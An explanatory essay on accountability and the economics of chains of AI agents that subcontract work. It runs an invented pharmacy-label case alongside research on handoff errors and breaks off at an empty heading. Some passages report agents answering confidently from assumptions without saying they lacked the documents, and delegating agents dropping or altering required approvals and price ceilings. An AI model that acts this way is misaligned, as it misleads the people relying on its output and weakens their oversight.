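# Cheap contracting between AI agents, and who answers when divided work does harm

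## The people, firms and agents in a chain of delegated work

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and take actions towards a goal, with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment account. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and place orders. An agent can also pass part of its work to another agent, which may belong to a different company. Finding a supplier, agreeing terms and handing over the work once took staff time on both sides, but software can now do much of this cheaply. A job that one firm used to do itself may therefore be split among several. If the result injures someone, it can be hard to establish who should answer for it. This difficulty is older than language models. Political theorists described it in government departments, and computer ethicists later found it in software companies.

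Long chains of agents are rare for now. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups for the Australian government and found that few organisations connect agents to one another by design. The main exception is coding tools, which start several agents to work on parts of a job in parallel. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that maintains a standard for messages between agents, reports wider use. Its *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations that support the standard and lists uses in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. The foundation has an interest in promoting its standard, but the two accounts are compatible, since the use it describes most fully is a phone assistant passing a request to an app, which is one step between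 two firms that already know each other.

### How an agent works

Reid and colleagues define an agent by a loop in which the model plans a next step, carries it out with a tool, observes the outcome and repeats until the task is finished. Two layers of ordinary software surround the model. The "harness" runs the loop by turning the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text, and it can pause for a person's approval. The "scaffold" gives the model access to tools, files and memory. A program that sends one sentence to a model and prints the translation is not an agent under this definition, because it has no loop.

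The loop matters for accountability because the person who sets the goal no longer sets the steps. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, how often it should check back with the user, and whether it may delegate some of the work to people or other AI agents.

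"Agent" has a much older meaning in law, where it refers to someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that current software cannot give that kind of agreement. Here, "agent" always means the software.

### An invented example and its parties

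The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A pharmacy uses an agent to prepare medicine labels for patients who read different languages. The agent buys prescription reading from vendor A and label translation from vendor B. Both vendors' agents run on a model from the same developer. A doctor prescribes one tablet weekly. Vendor A's output drops the word "weekly". Vendor B's agent receives a direction with no frequency and writes "daily" on the translated label. A pharmacist approves the whole batch of labels, and the patient takes a tablet every day and is injured.

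| Party | What it does | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Wants the task done and sets the goal | The pharmacy's manager |
| Deployer | Puts an agent to use in its own business | The pharmacy, which also employs the pharmacist |
| Orchestrator | Divides the task and assigns the parts | The pharmacy's agent |
| Subcontracted agents | Carry out the parts | The agents of vendors A and B |
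| Developer | Makes a model or an agent | The firm behind the shared model; each vendor, for its own agent |
| Tool and cloud suppliers | Provide the servers, data and software that agents need | The firms that host the vendors' systems |
| Outsider | Bears the harm without having arranged the work | The patient |

One firm can hold several of these roles. Vendor A is a developer to the pharmacy and a customer of the firm that made the model. Firms like Vendor A already form a market. Gabison and Xian distinguish companies that sell general-purpose agents, companies that sell specialists for one line of work, and established software houses that add agents to existing products. Most of these companies get their models from somebody else. A hospital radiologist might use such an agent for a first reading of a scan, or an insurance customer might have one assemble a claim from bills and accident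 reports. Buying an agent is attractive because, as Reid and colleagues observe, the customer needs no technical expertise of its own. But buying also means that the pharmacy could hire two vendors with separate names and contracts without learning that both depend on the same model.

### How one firm's agent passes work to another's

A handoff is the point at which one agent or firm passes work and information to the next. A delegation chain is the sequence of handoffs from the person who wanted the task done to whoever carried it out. A firm can impose its own rules on internal handoffs, but it has to rely on contracts or platform terms for handoffs with other firms. Reid and colleagues base their three tiers of governance on this difference.

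Open standards have made handoffs between strangers much easier to build. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to outside tools and data (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different firms find one another, delegate tasks and return results. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy and how it may pay. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in.

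*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the messages step by step. The supplier's agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that lists its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The customer's agent reads the card and sends a request. If the request needs more than a quick reply, the supplier's agent opens a task with its own ID number. The task's status starts as "submitted", changes to "working", and ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". It can also pause at "input required" until the customer supplies something missing. The supplier's agent returns whatever the task produces as an "artifact", such as a file or text.

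The standard treats the supplier's agent as opaque, so the customer sees its card, the task number and the task's states, but not its tools, memory, model or plan. Suppose the pharmacy's agent uses A2A and receives a line of text from vendor A with the state "completed". That state shows that vendor A's agent has stopped work, but not whether the text matches the prescription. Vendor B's agent could have stopped at "input required" and asked how often the patient should take the tablet. The standard allows this, but whether an agent asks depends on how its vendor built it. Because an orchestrator can choose suppliers by reading their cards, the pharmacy's staff may never have heard of either vendor.

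### Three things that "accountability" covers

*Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* raises the question of whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the card issuer is accountable when an agent makes a fraudulent or mistaken purchase, and offers a signed audit trail in response. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, likewise presents AP2's mandates as a durable record of consent. Such a record can settle what the user authorised, but who bears the loss and whether anyone was in a position to catch the mistake are separate questions.

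Auditability concerns whether someone can find out afterwards what happened, liability concerns who must pay, and oversight concerns who can notice a problem and stop it in time. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on the others. The pharmacy might have a perfect log showing that vendor A lost the word "weekly", but vendor A might have no money to compensate the patient. A court might order the pharmacy to pay without learning which vendor made the first mistake. The pharmacist had the power to stop the label, but that power was of little use if the pharmacist could not read the language on it.

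Academic writing on accountability often starts from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens. He describes it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain itself to a "forum", which can question the actor, pass judgment and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The forum in the pharmacy case might be a court, a professional regulator or a journalist. Auditability gives the forum evidence to examine, and liability is one of the consequences it can impose. Oversight fits the definition less well because it has to work before there is any harm to explain.

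Cooper and colleagues add that the party who answers for a harm need not be the one who did wrong. A legal system may pick a firm because it has the money to pay, because it can explain what happened, or because of its place in a hierarchy. Gabison and Xian note that under United States law a principal may be liable for "negligent selection" if it took too little care in choosing an agent, and for "negligent supervision" if it failed to monitor one. They expect claims to rest more on supervision once an AI agent is itself choosing other agents for the subtasks.

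### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson preferred to judge each official personally, because he thought that two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation collectively, distort the idea of responsibility. He asked whether an official's conduct helped to cause the outcome, and whether the official acted knowingly and freely. Each test has its familiar excuses ("it would have happened without me", "I did not know"), and much of Thompson's argument concerns when such excuses should count.

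The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and restated her argument in 2022 as one of Cooper's co-authors. She argued that the events immediately before a computer failure are often far removed from anyone's decision. She found many hands at four levels. In the companies that produce software, no single person is responsible for every development decision. Within a company, separate groups write separate modules and bring in code from outside. The program then interacts with other programs, which may themselves be unreliable, and runs on hardware that can also fail. Nissenbaum also warned against making the computer a scapegoat, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. This warning matters for AI agents too, because people readily describe them as colleagues or assistants.

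A classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists among the causes software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and tended to ignore them. A pharmacist who approves labels by the batch may be in a similar position. The encyclopedia entry adds that responsibility remains in such cases, because many of the people involved could have acted differently, but it is hard to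 identify which of them should answer for the outcome.

Thompson and Nissenbaum were mostly concerned with people inside an organisation, or with a firm that assembled other people's components into a product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this picture is out of date. Companies now rent much of their software as a service, which the supplier keeps running and controlling. An outcome then depends on several organisations, typically with none in overall control, and data flows from those "upstream" to those "downstream". Some may not know that the others exist, and a firm can rarely see more than a step or two along the chain. The firms involved can change from one run to the next, depending on the data, so the full chain may become apparent only after it has produced its result.

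This removes a fallback that Thompson disliked but an injured person could at least use. A single organisation has a head to blame and one treasury to claim from, while the pharmacy and its vendors share neither. Reid and colleagues want every agent to have an identifiable party who answers for it. That would help the patient find the firms, but it would do less to apportion fault between them because, as Reid and colleagues also stress, some failures arise from the interaction and cannot be broken down into the faults of individual agents. Cobbe and colleagues warn that rules aimed at the wrong firm can shield the one that controls the technology, though they do not conclude that everyone in a chain is equally responsible or that a single firm is never the right one to hold to account.

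Researchers disagree about how far better engineering could fix this. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through reused models as a technical challenge that people can meet. Cobbe and colleagues are less hopeful about chains that cross company boundaries, where a firm may not know what information to keep or who will later ask for it.

In the invented case, vendor A can say that a direction with no frequency is visibly incomplete, and that anyone later in the chain could have queried it. Vendor B never saw the prescription, and can say that tablets are usually taken daily. The developer sold a general-purpose model and may not have known that any pharmacy depended on it. The pharmacy paid two specialists for work it could not do itself, and the pharmacist relied on both. These points could all be true. Who should answer for the harm also depends partly on unsettled facts, including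 what the vendors' contracts promised, whether the pharmacist could read the label, and whether a person or the pharmacy's agent chose the vendors.

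## What cheaper contracting does to the choice between making and buying

The pharmacy in the invented case could have employed people to read prescriptions and translate labels. Instead it bought both services, and its agent could send the vendors work at almost no cost. This choice, which economists call the make-or-buy decision, affects accountability because each new supplier adds another owner to the delegation chain. Cheaper contracting favours buying if nothing else changes. But the technology that makes outside suppliers easier to hire also makes the work easier to do in-house, so it is unclear whether chains will get longer.

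### Why firms do some of their own work

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies exist if prices can coordinate production. A worker usually changes departments because a manager orders it, whatever the two departments would pay. Coase answered that using the market is costly, because a buyer has to discover the relevant prices and then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces these contracts with a single one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits in return for a wage.

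Such a contract is most useful when the buyer cannot foresee what it will need. A supplier may not mind which of several jobs it does next month, but the customer does, and doesn't yet know which it will want. Coase therefore expected firms to appear where very short contracts would be unsatisfactory. But if the pharmacy's agent can agree a new contract for every label, the pharmacy no longer has to forecast how many labels it will need in each language.

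Coase also noticed that a sales tax makes firms larger, because it applies to work bought from another company but not to the same work done in-house. His reasoning extends to any rule that treats bought and in-house work differently, including liability rules.

The economist Oliver Williamson later explained which transactions are costly. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) summarises his argument that people cannot foresee everything, the future is uncertain, and some parties will exploit the gaps in a contract. These problems do the most damage when one side has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship, which Williamson called asset specificity. If the pharmacy rebuilds its label software around vendor A's format, for example, vendor A can then raise its price by almost as much as another rebuild would cost. Economists call this hold-up, and a firm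 that expects it may prefer to do the work itself.

An agent's ability to find ten alternative vendors in a minute does not solve hold-up if switching to each one would require a separate rebuild, though a shared format might. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, give the example of a company's main system of records, which is so costly and risky to replace that much of the business stays tied to it even when the company outsources other tasks.

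### Which costs agents lower

Agents lower the costs before a deal more clearly than those after it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity?*, expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. Search is the most obvious example, because an agent can ask many suppliers for quotes in parallel and compare thousands of options where a person would look at a few.

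Easier search has limits, however. An agent may not fully understand what its owner wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of possible partners on people's behalf. When enough features of a match matter, small errors in how the clones represent their owners add up, and a person does better by meeting just two candidates. Easier search can also cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applications, where easily produced AI-written letters can flood employers and make it harder for them to pick the right person.

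Negotiation also gets cheaper, because an agent's time costs little. An agent can bargain with many suppliers at once, start months early, and haggle over purchases that were once too small to be worth negotiating. But Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which some agents got much better deals than others, and warn of a race to the bottom. Each owner has a reason to pick an agent that is less eager to settle than the other side's, and if everyone does so, some worthwhile deals will fail.

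Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) observe in *Going Headless?* that software suppliers have standardised most commercial terms, so what remains to settle in drafting a contract is largely how to arrange the data. For example, one service writes dates with the month first and another starts with the year. Language models can do much of the work of converting between such formats. Klein and Wieczorek argue that earlier attempts to link company software failed because fixed formats broke whenever one system changed. They also recall a harder problem from those years, which is that two services can agree on a field's name but disagree about its meaning. An agent also cannot write down every contingency in advance, which is why Hadfield and Koh compare the goals that developers set for AI systems to incomplete contracts.

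The sources disagree about how much agents lower the cost of checking work. Shahidi and colleagues list monitoring among the tasks that agents could perform at very low cost. Hydari and Muzaffar treat it separately, because agents make it much cheaper to call on a supplier's software but not equally cheap to defend the result. An agent may also take different steps on two runs of the same request, so one good result is weak evidence about the next. *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, an essay in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, adds the problem of fraud. AI can invent a company, its website and its reviewers, and a buyer might need an expensive model to tell real vendors from fake ones. The essay's evidence comes from scams on shoppers, so applying it to business purchasing is conjecture. Both views of checking can be right for different kinds of work. Software can compare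 a date with the form it came from, but a pharmacist who does not read the patient's language cannot easily check a translated label.

Enforcing contracts between agents depends on institutions that are still missing. Shahidi and colleagues expect digital identities, verified credentials and reputation records to make commitments between agents easier to enforce. Hadfield and Koh point out that a company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and that agents have no comparable registration system. A buyer that wants its money back must therefore still find a legal person with assets.

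### A threshold for doing the work in-house

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, reduce the make-or-buy decision to one comparison. A company needs q units a year of some recurring work, such as contract reviews. Buying costs p per unit. Doing the work in-house costs c per unit, plus a fixed amount F each year for the necessary knowledge, oversight and coordination. The company therefore compares q × p with F + q × c. As long as p is greater than c, in-house work is cheaper once the yearly volume exceeds

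q* = F/(p − c).

Suppose F is $100,000, p is $500 and c is $300. Each unit done in-house saves $200, so the company needs 500 units a year to recover the fixed cost. The table shows how this threshold changes.

| Change | F | p | c | Threshold q* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | $500 | $300 | 500 | |
| Outside price falls | $100,000 | $400 | $300 | 1,000 | More buying |
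| In-house unit cost falls | $100,000 | $500 | $100 | 250 | More making |
| Fixed cost halves | $50,000 | $500 | $300 | 250 | More making |
| Outside price and in-house unit cost both fall by $100 | $100,000 | $400 | $200 | 500 | No change |

AI could cause all of these changes, since a vendor and its customer can rent the same model. The choice depends on F and on the gap between the outside price p and the in-house unit cost c. If p falls below c, buying is cheaper at any volume. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the net effect is ambiguous in theory, so it has to be determined from evidence.

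Cheaper contracting lowers p, the outside price. Suppose the price of $500 consists of a $420 fee and $80 spent on finding the vendor and agreeing terms. If agents cut the $80 to almost nothing, the threshold rises from 500 to about 833 units, and more companies buy. But if each customer then has to spend $60 checking every unit, p is $480 and the threshold rises only to about 556.

The threshold applies to one category of work at a time, so a company can make some things and buy others. Small firms buy more of what they need because fewer of their needs reach the threshold. A pharmacy with a few dozen labels a year in a given language is far below any plausible threshold for employing a translator, while a national chain might be above it. The formula has no separate term for the cost of a harmful mistake, so buying would seem cheaper than it really is to a firm that could leave that cost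 with a vendor or a patient.

### The case for smaller firms

Klein and Wieczorek argue that agents will break up many large firms. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for businesses organised this way. Their argument starts with the cost of connecting suppliers. If every supplier's system has to connect to every other, 10 suppliers need 45 connections and 100 suppliers need 4,950. If each connects once to a shared standard such as MCP, 100 suppliers need 100 connections.

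The firm also has to check the results. Klein and Wieczorek expect the cost of checking each supplier's own output to grow slowly, because a firm can reuse the same tests. Checking that the suppliers' outputs agree with one another costs more, since in the worst case the firm has to compare every pair. In their formula, this part of the cost grows with the square of the number of suppliers on a task, so going from two suppliers to ten multiplies it by 25. They therefore expect fragmentation to work where tasks mostly involve reading data or where mistakes are easy to reverse, and to fail in safety-critical control systems and core financial ledgers.

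Their second reason is that knowledge goes out of date. In medicine, law, compliance and software, a specialist can spread the cost of staying current over hundreds of clients, which an in-house team cannot do. Where knowledge is more stable, as in logistics or manufacturing, they expect AI to make firms larger.

The pharmacy is hard to place in this scheme. Medicine is on the list of fast-changing fields, but the dose on a translated label has to match the dose on the prescription, and cross-checks like this make extra suppliers expensive. Klein and Wieczorek expect regulation to limit fragmentation in healthcare. Their evidence is thin. They cite how quickly a new tool can be connected through MCP and how easily one search provider can be swapped for another, and they leave a proper test to future work. They also predict that only some firms will be smaller, with a few very large orchestrators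 surrounded by many tiny suppliers.

### The case for larger firms

Hadfield and Koh give reasons to expect firms to grow larger instead. Many of the usual explanations for why firms stop growing depend on human limits. People communicate slowly, know things they cannot put into words, and may avoid work when nobody is watching. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can at least try to build them without a motive to avoid work.

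Williamson had modeled a related limit in 1967. As Klein and Wieczorek explain it, each layer of management passes on only a fraction of the control exercised above it. If that fraction is 90%, about 66% of the original control is left after four layers. If better monitoring raised the fraction to 95%, a firm could have eight layers before control fell to the same level.

Hadfield and Koh add that agents produce data as they work. A firm can use this data to improve one agent and then copy the improvement to all the others, which favours firms that already do a lot of the same work. Skills may also carry over between industries. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), an economy can shift suddenly from many specialists to a few firms that operate across many industries if it becomes cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm and markets value similar capabilities.

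Noahpinion also predicts large firms, but for a different reason. If it is expensive to establish that a stranger's agent is reliable, and the agent may behave differently next month, companies will prefer to deal with agents they control. The essay predicts many one-person businesses in trades where long-term trust matters little, and a few giant employers elsewhere.

The assumption about shirking is the weakest part of this case. Hadfield and Koh stress in the same chapter that developers cannot be sure which goals a trained system is pursuing, so a firm with thousands of agents would still have to monitor them. Larger firms would not necessarily have fewer handoffs. One company could run the pharmacy's whole chain with the same number of agents, and the word "weekly" could still get lost between two of them. But the patient would have only one company to claim against.

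### Work can move out while responsibility stays

Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish between two boundaries. They think the arguments about firm size miss this distinction by treating a task as either inside a firm or outside it. The interface boundary is where a user makes a request and software routes the work. The accountability boundary is where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result, signs it off and defends it afterwards. An auditor's agent may send documents to an outside service for data extraction, but the auditor still signs the opinion and keeps the supporting file.

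In their theory, two conditions determine whether responsibility can move with the work. Verification cost is what it takes to establish that an output is correct, complete and fit to act on. Responsibility transferability is the extent to which a contract, a warranty, insurance or professional rules allow someone else to answer for the output. Low verification cost is not enough by itself, because a lawyer can check every citation in a brief and still be responsible for filing it.

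Hydari and Muzaffar derive three strategies from these conditions:

- **Component:** a firm buys the work from outside when checking is cheap and responsibility can move, as with extracting data from standard forms.
- **Integrated:** a firm keeps the records, review and sign-off when checking is expensive or responsibility cannot move. Outside software may still do some of the computing.
- **Dual-track:** a firm splits a bundle of work. A legal business might buy citation checks and first drafts but keep control of the final opinion.

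The pharmacy bought label translation as a component. Under this theory, that was a mistake if the pharmacist could not check the label, or if the pharmacist kept the professional duties whatever the vendor's contract promised. Hydari and Muzaffar call this mistake "boundary misconfiguration". They expect it to produce "rule debt", which builds up when a firm's working rules move into prompts that nobody owns, tests or compares with official policy. A rule about when to query an incomplete prescription could easily end up in such a prompt.

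The accountability boundary can move over time. Certification, insurance and better testing make responsibility easier to transfer, while a visible failure can lead firms to bring work back in-house. Hydari and Muzaffar cite automated investment advice, which developed within the existing rules for registered advisers as American regulators clarified their expectations for disclosure and the oversight of algorithms.

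This account fits professional work better than either prediction about firm size, because it explains how a firm can buy more and still answer for the result. But it rests on illustrations rather than measurements. Someone could test it by comparing how quickly work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check move to outside suppliers. Single cases are poor tests, because a firm that keeps control confirms the theory, while one that gives up control is treated as having made a mistake. Hydari and Muzaffar also assume that firms in the customer's field are actually held accountable. A firm that expects to escape blame has less reason to keep the evidence.

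### What companies and individuals have done so far

The most detailed evidence comes from legal services, where a company can give the same kind of work to its own lawyers, a cheaper outside firm or an expensive one. Zhang and colleagues used census survey data from 42 American states to estimate the share of privately employed lawyers who work outside the legal-services industry, mostly as in-house counsel. It was 22.8% in 2010, 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024, so nearly all the move in-house came before generative AI. The 2024 figure is about three percentage points below the trend of the 2010s and about two points above the flatter trend of 2016 to 2022. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire noticeably more in-house lawyers. The estimate was 0.4% fewer for each extra percentage point of adoption, with a standard error of 1.1%.

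These figures are weak evidence that nothing is changing, because they stop in 2024 and a legal department can take on more work without hiring anyone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI was not yet reliable enough to replace outside counsel on complicated matters. In an October 2026 evaluation on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, the leading model met every requirement on about 25% of tasks, up from a best result of about 7% in May, so unreliability may not hold companies back for long. Zhang and both colleagues work for micro1, which publishes its own legal AI benchmarks, but neither the employment data nor the Harvey results come from micro1.

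Individuals have changed their behaviour more. Excluding prisoner petitions, the share of federal civil cases in which someone appeared without a lawyer rose from 11.6% in fiscal 2022 to 16.8% in fiscal 2025, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoner petitions in the same 89 court districts, so that local changes, such as a new filing fee, would affect both groups and cancel out. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoner petitions, or 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier upward trend. The increase was large in civil rights suits, where a litigant has to write a complaint, and small in contract and labour cases. The pattern and timing are consistent with AI as a cause but do not rule out other gradual changes.

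Although more people represented themselves, household spending on legal services in 2025, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1% above its trend from the 2010s. Some of the people who now represent themselves would probably never have hired a lawyer.

Companies may instead be moving work from one outside supplier to another. Revenue at the 100 largest American law firms grew by 13% in 2025, but billable hours at a sample of 50 of them grew by only 0.1%. Midsize firms, which are cheaper, reported growth in hours of roughly 5% in the second half of the year. Zhang and colleagues note that work began moving to cheaper firms before generative AI. Switching suppliers can change who is in a delegation chain without changing how many owners the chain has.

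The spread of broadband gives clearer support to the idea that cheaper communication leads firms to buy more from outside. Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing*, studied France in the 2000s, when broadband reached firms at different times. Connected firms spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations themselves. Jobs outside the firms' core business became concentrated in specialist subcontractors. Highly skilled workers gained pay when firms outsourced their jobs, while low-skilled workers lost out. The parallel with AI is incomplete because broadband mainly made it easier to deal with a supplier, whereas AI can also do the supplier's work, which lowers the in-house cost as well as the outside price.

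Company size is weak evidence of how much a company outsources. A working paper by Kim and Koning, reported by Noahpinion, found that new "AI-native" companies have about 25% fewer employees than their peers. These companies might be buying more from other firms or doing the same work in-house with software. Even those using software in-house would usually be renting a model from a developer, so a company with few employees and no subcontractors can still depend on an outside supplier for most of its work.

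In all of these studies, people or companies chose their own suppliers, with software as an aid at most, so none of them tested agents that hire other agents. The consultation by Reid and colleagues suggests that such agents are still unusual. The French experience is probably the better guide for routine work that a small firm needs only occasionally, such as label translation, and there cheaper contracting should lead to more buying. The legal evidence is more relevant to work that a professional has to sign, where the cost of finding a supplier was never the main obstacle to buying.

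## How errors enter and spread when agents hand work on

Dividing a job among agents changes its cost and can make errors more or less likely. Agents can lose information at each handoff, but an agent that starts fresh with a short brief can be more accurate than one that has worked on a long job from the beginning. Experiments have found both effects, and which is stronger depends mostly on how much information agents pass on at each handoff and whether anyone checks it.

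### How the word "weekly" gets lost

Vendor A's agent has the whole prescription but passes on only part of it. Suppose the pharmacy's agent has asked for the text in a fixed format, with fields for the drug, the strength and the dose but none for how often to take it. Vendor A's agent enters "one tablet" in the dose field and leaves out "weekly". The output fits the requested format, and the task's status changes to "completed". Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded failures of this kind between agents working for separate organisations. A fact sometimes appeared in the agents' messages but never reached the matching field in either side's records. Agents that delegated work also dropped, narrowed or broadened conditions such as price ceilings and required approvals.

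Vendor B's agent receives "one tablet" and a target language. It cannot tell whether the doctor left out the frequency, vendor A lost it, or the pharmacy prints it elsewhere on the label. It adds "daily" without asking. In experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues, when agents were asked about documents they did not have, some said so, and others answered from assumptions without mentioning that the documents were missing.

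Vendor B's guess makes vendor A's omission harder to find, because "one tablet daily" looks like a finished label. To catch the mistake, someone who knows both languages has to compare the label with the original prescription. Of the three firms, only the pharmacy has both documents.

### What a handoff costs in reliability

A single agent could read the prescription and write the label without a handoff. But over a long job, its record of earlier work grows, and language models tend to make more mistakes when they have more text to process. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares this loss with the loss at handoffs. In the simplest version of its model, the divided system gives each step to a new agent, which starts from a note that the previous agent wrote.

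| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Number of steps in the task | |
| k | Tokens (words or fragments of words) that each step adds to the record | 400 |
| s | Tokens in the note that one agent leaves for the next | 300 |
| λ | Reliability that a step loses for each extra token the agent carries | 0.000005 |
| h | Reliability lost at each handoff because the note leaves something out | 0.02 |

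λ and h are measured in logarithms of success probabilities, so the losses from successive steps can be added. At values this small they are close to ordinary probabilities, so an h of 0.02 means a handoff adds about a 2% chance of failure. The linear case assumes that every extra token does the same harm.

By step t, the single agent carries k(t − 1) tokens from earlier steps, while a new agent carries only the s tokens of its note. The single agent's extra loss at that step is therefore λ(k(t − 1) − s). Over all the steps from the second to the last, this comes to (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs). The divided system makes L − 1 handoffs and loses (L − 1)h. Division is more reliable when the single agent's extra loss is the larger of the two, which happens when

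L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

With the values in the table, the right-hand side is 21.5, so a single agent does better up to 21 steps and the divided system does better from 22. Halving h to 0.01 lowers the crossover to 11.5. If a longer record does no harm, so that λ is zero, there is no crossover and every handoff only makes the result worse. In a long task, it is best to give each agent about √(2h/(λk)) steps, or 4.5 with these values, rather than hand over after every step.

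Cheaper contracting reduces what the pharmacy pays to find a vendor and agree terms, but by itself it does not change what the note leaves out. h falls only if someone changes what the agents pass on, for example by sending the prescription along with the extracted text. A firm that divides its work because handoffs have become cheap may therefore split up short jobs, such as reading and translating one label, that one agent would have done more reliably. The model assumes that all the agents are equally skilled, so it leaves out a good reason for hiring vendors, which is that a specialist may make fewer mistakes in its own part.

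### A test on bookkeeping

Anchan and Sen tested the model on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. An agent had to keep a running balance, and some transactions referred only by number to an amount from several entries earlier. In the divided version, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open items and the recent amounts. They measured separately how fast a single agent got worse and how much information a note lost, then used those measurements to predict the results of both systems.

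The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when it carried fewer than 2,000 tokens to 71% when it carried more than 36,000. The divided system did better at every ledger length, reaching the correct final balance on 64%, 18% and 10% of the ledgers, against 49%, 4% and 0% for the single agent. The predictions, which used a measure that left out percentage fees, were within nine percentage points of the results.

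This result is encouraging for the theory, but the experiment used only one small model, gpt-oss-20b, on one kind of task. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions and the shortest ledger had 20, so the experiment did not test whether a single agent does better on short jobs. The estimate of h was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data do not establish that the notes lost anything. A system that balances only one long ledger in ten is also still too unreliable for bookkeeping. Anchan and Sen decided some details of the analysis after the runs were complete.

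A separate pilot with the same model shows that a single agent can also fail to follow an instruction. When about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text separated the instruction from the question, the agent left out the required answer line in 25.5% of its replies, though the arithmetic in most of those replies was still right. So giving the pharmacy's whole batch of labels to one agent would not guarantee that it followed every instruction to the end.

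### How far mistakes multiply

Mistakes also spread through the ledgers, because some transactions charged a fee as a percentage of the current balance. In the later part of the long ledgers, the divided system got only 3 of 55 fees wrong when the balance before the fee was right, but 283 of 340 when the balance was already wrong. An agent could work out the percentage correctly and still record the wrong fee because it started from the wrong balance.

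*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known figures for how much errors grow in teams of agents. It compares 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, with the same tools and instructions and matched computing budgets.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% |
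| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss one another's answers | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and reviews it | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus messages between the other agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues define amplification as the extra computing work that arises from coordination failures, so a value of 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. They estimate it from the tokens in each system's traces and use one value for each arrangement on all six benchmarks. They also report a more intuitive measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, against 53% for single agents. The independent agents worked in parallel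 with no handoffs, so we can learn little from the 17.2 about a chain like the pharmacy's.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to predict how well a given team would do. It explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit, but a much simpler formula, with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. Error amplification had no statistically significant effect of its own. The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations, but these came from benchmarks used in the fit, and its predictions of success rates on a new benchmark were much less reliable.

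The amplification figures understate how much the type of task mattered. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, where several agents could research different aspects of a company at once. Independent teams did 70% worse than single agents on a planning game in which each move depended on the last. The average effect across all tasks and team structures was close to zero. The most robust finding was that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. If this also holds for newer models, which can do much more alone, fewer jobs will benefit from a team.

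### What kinds of failure occur

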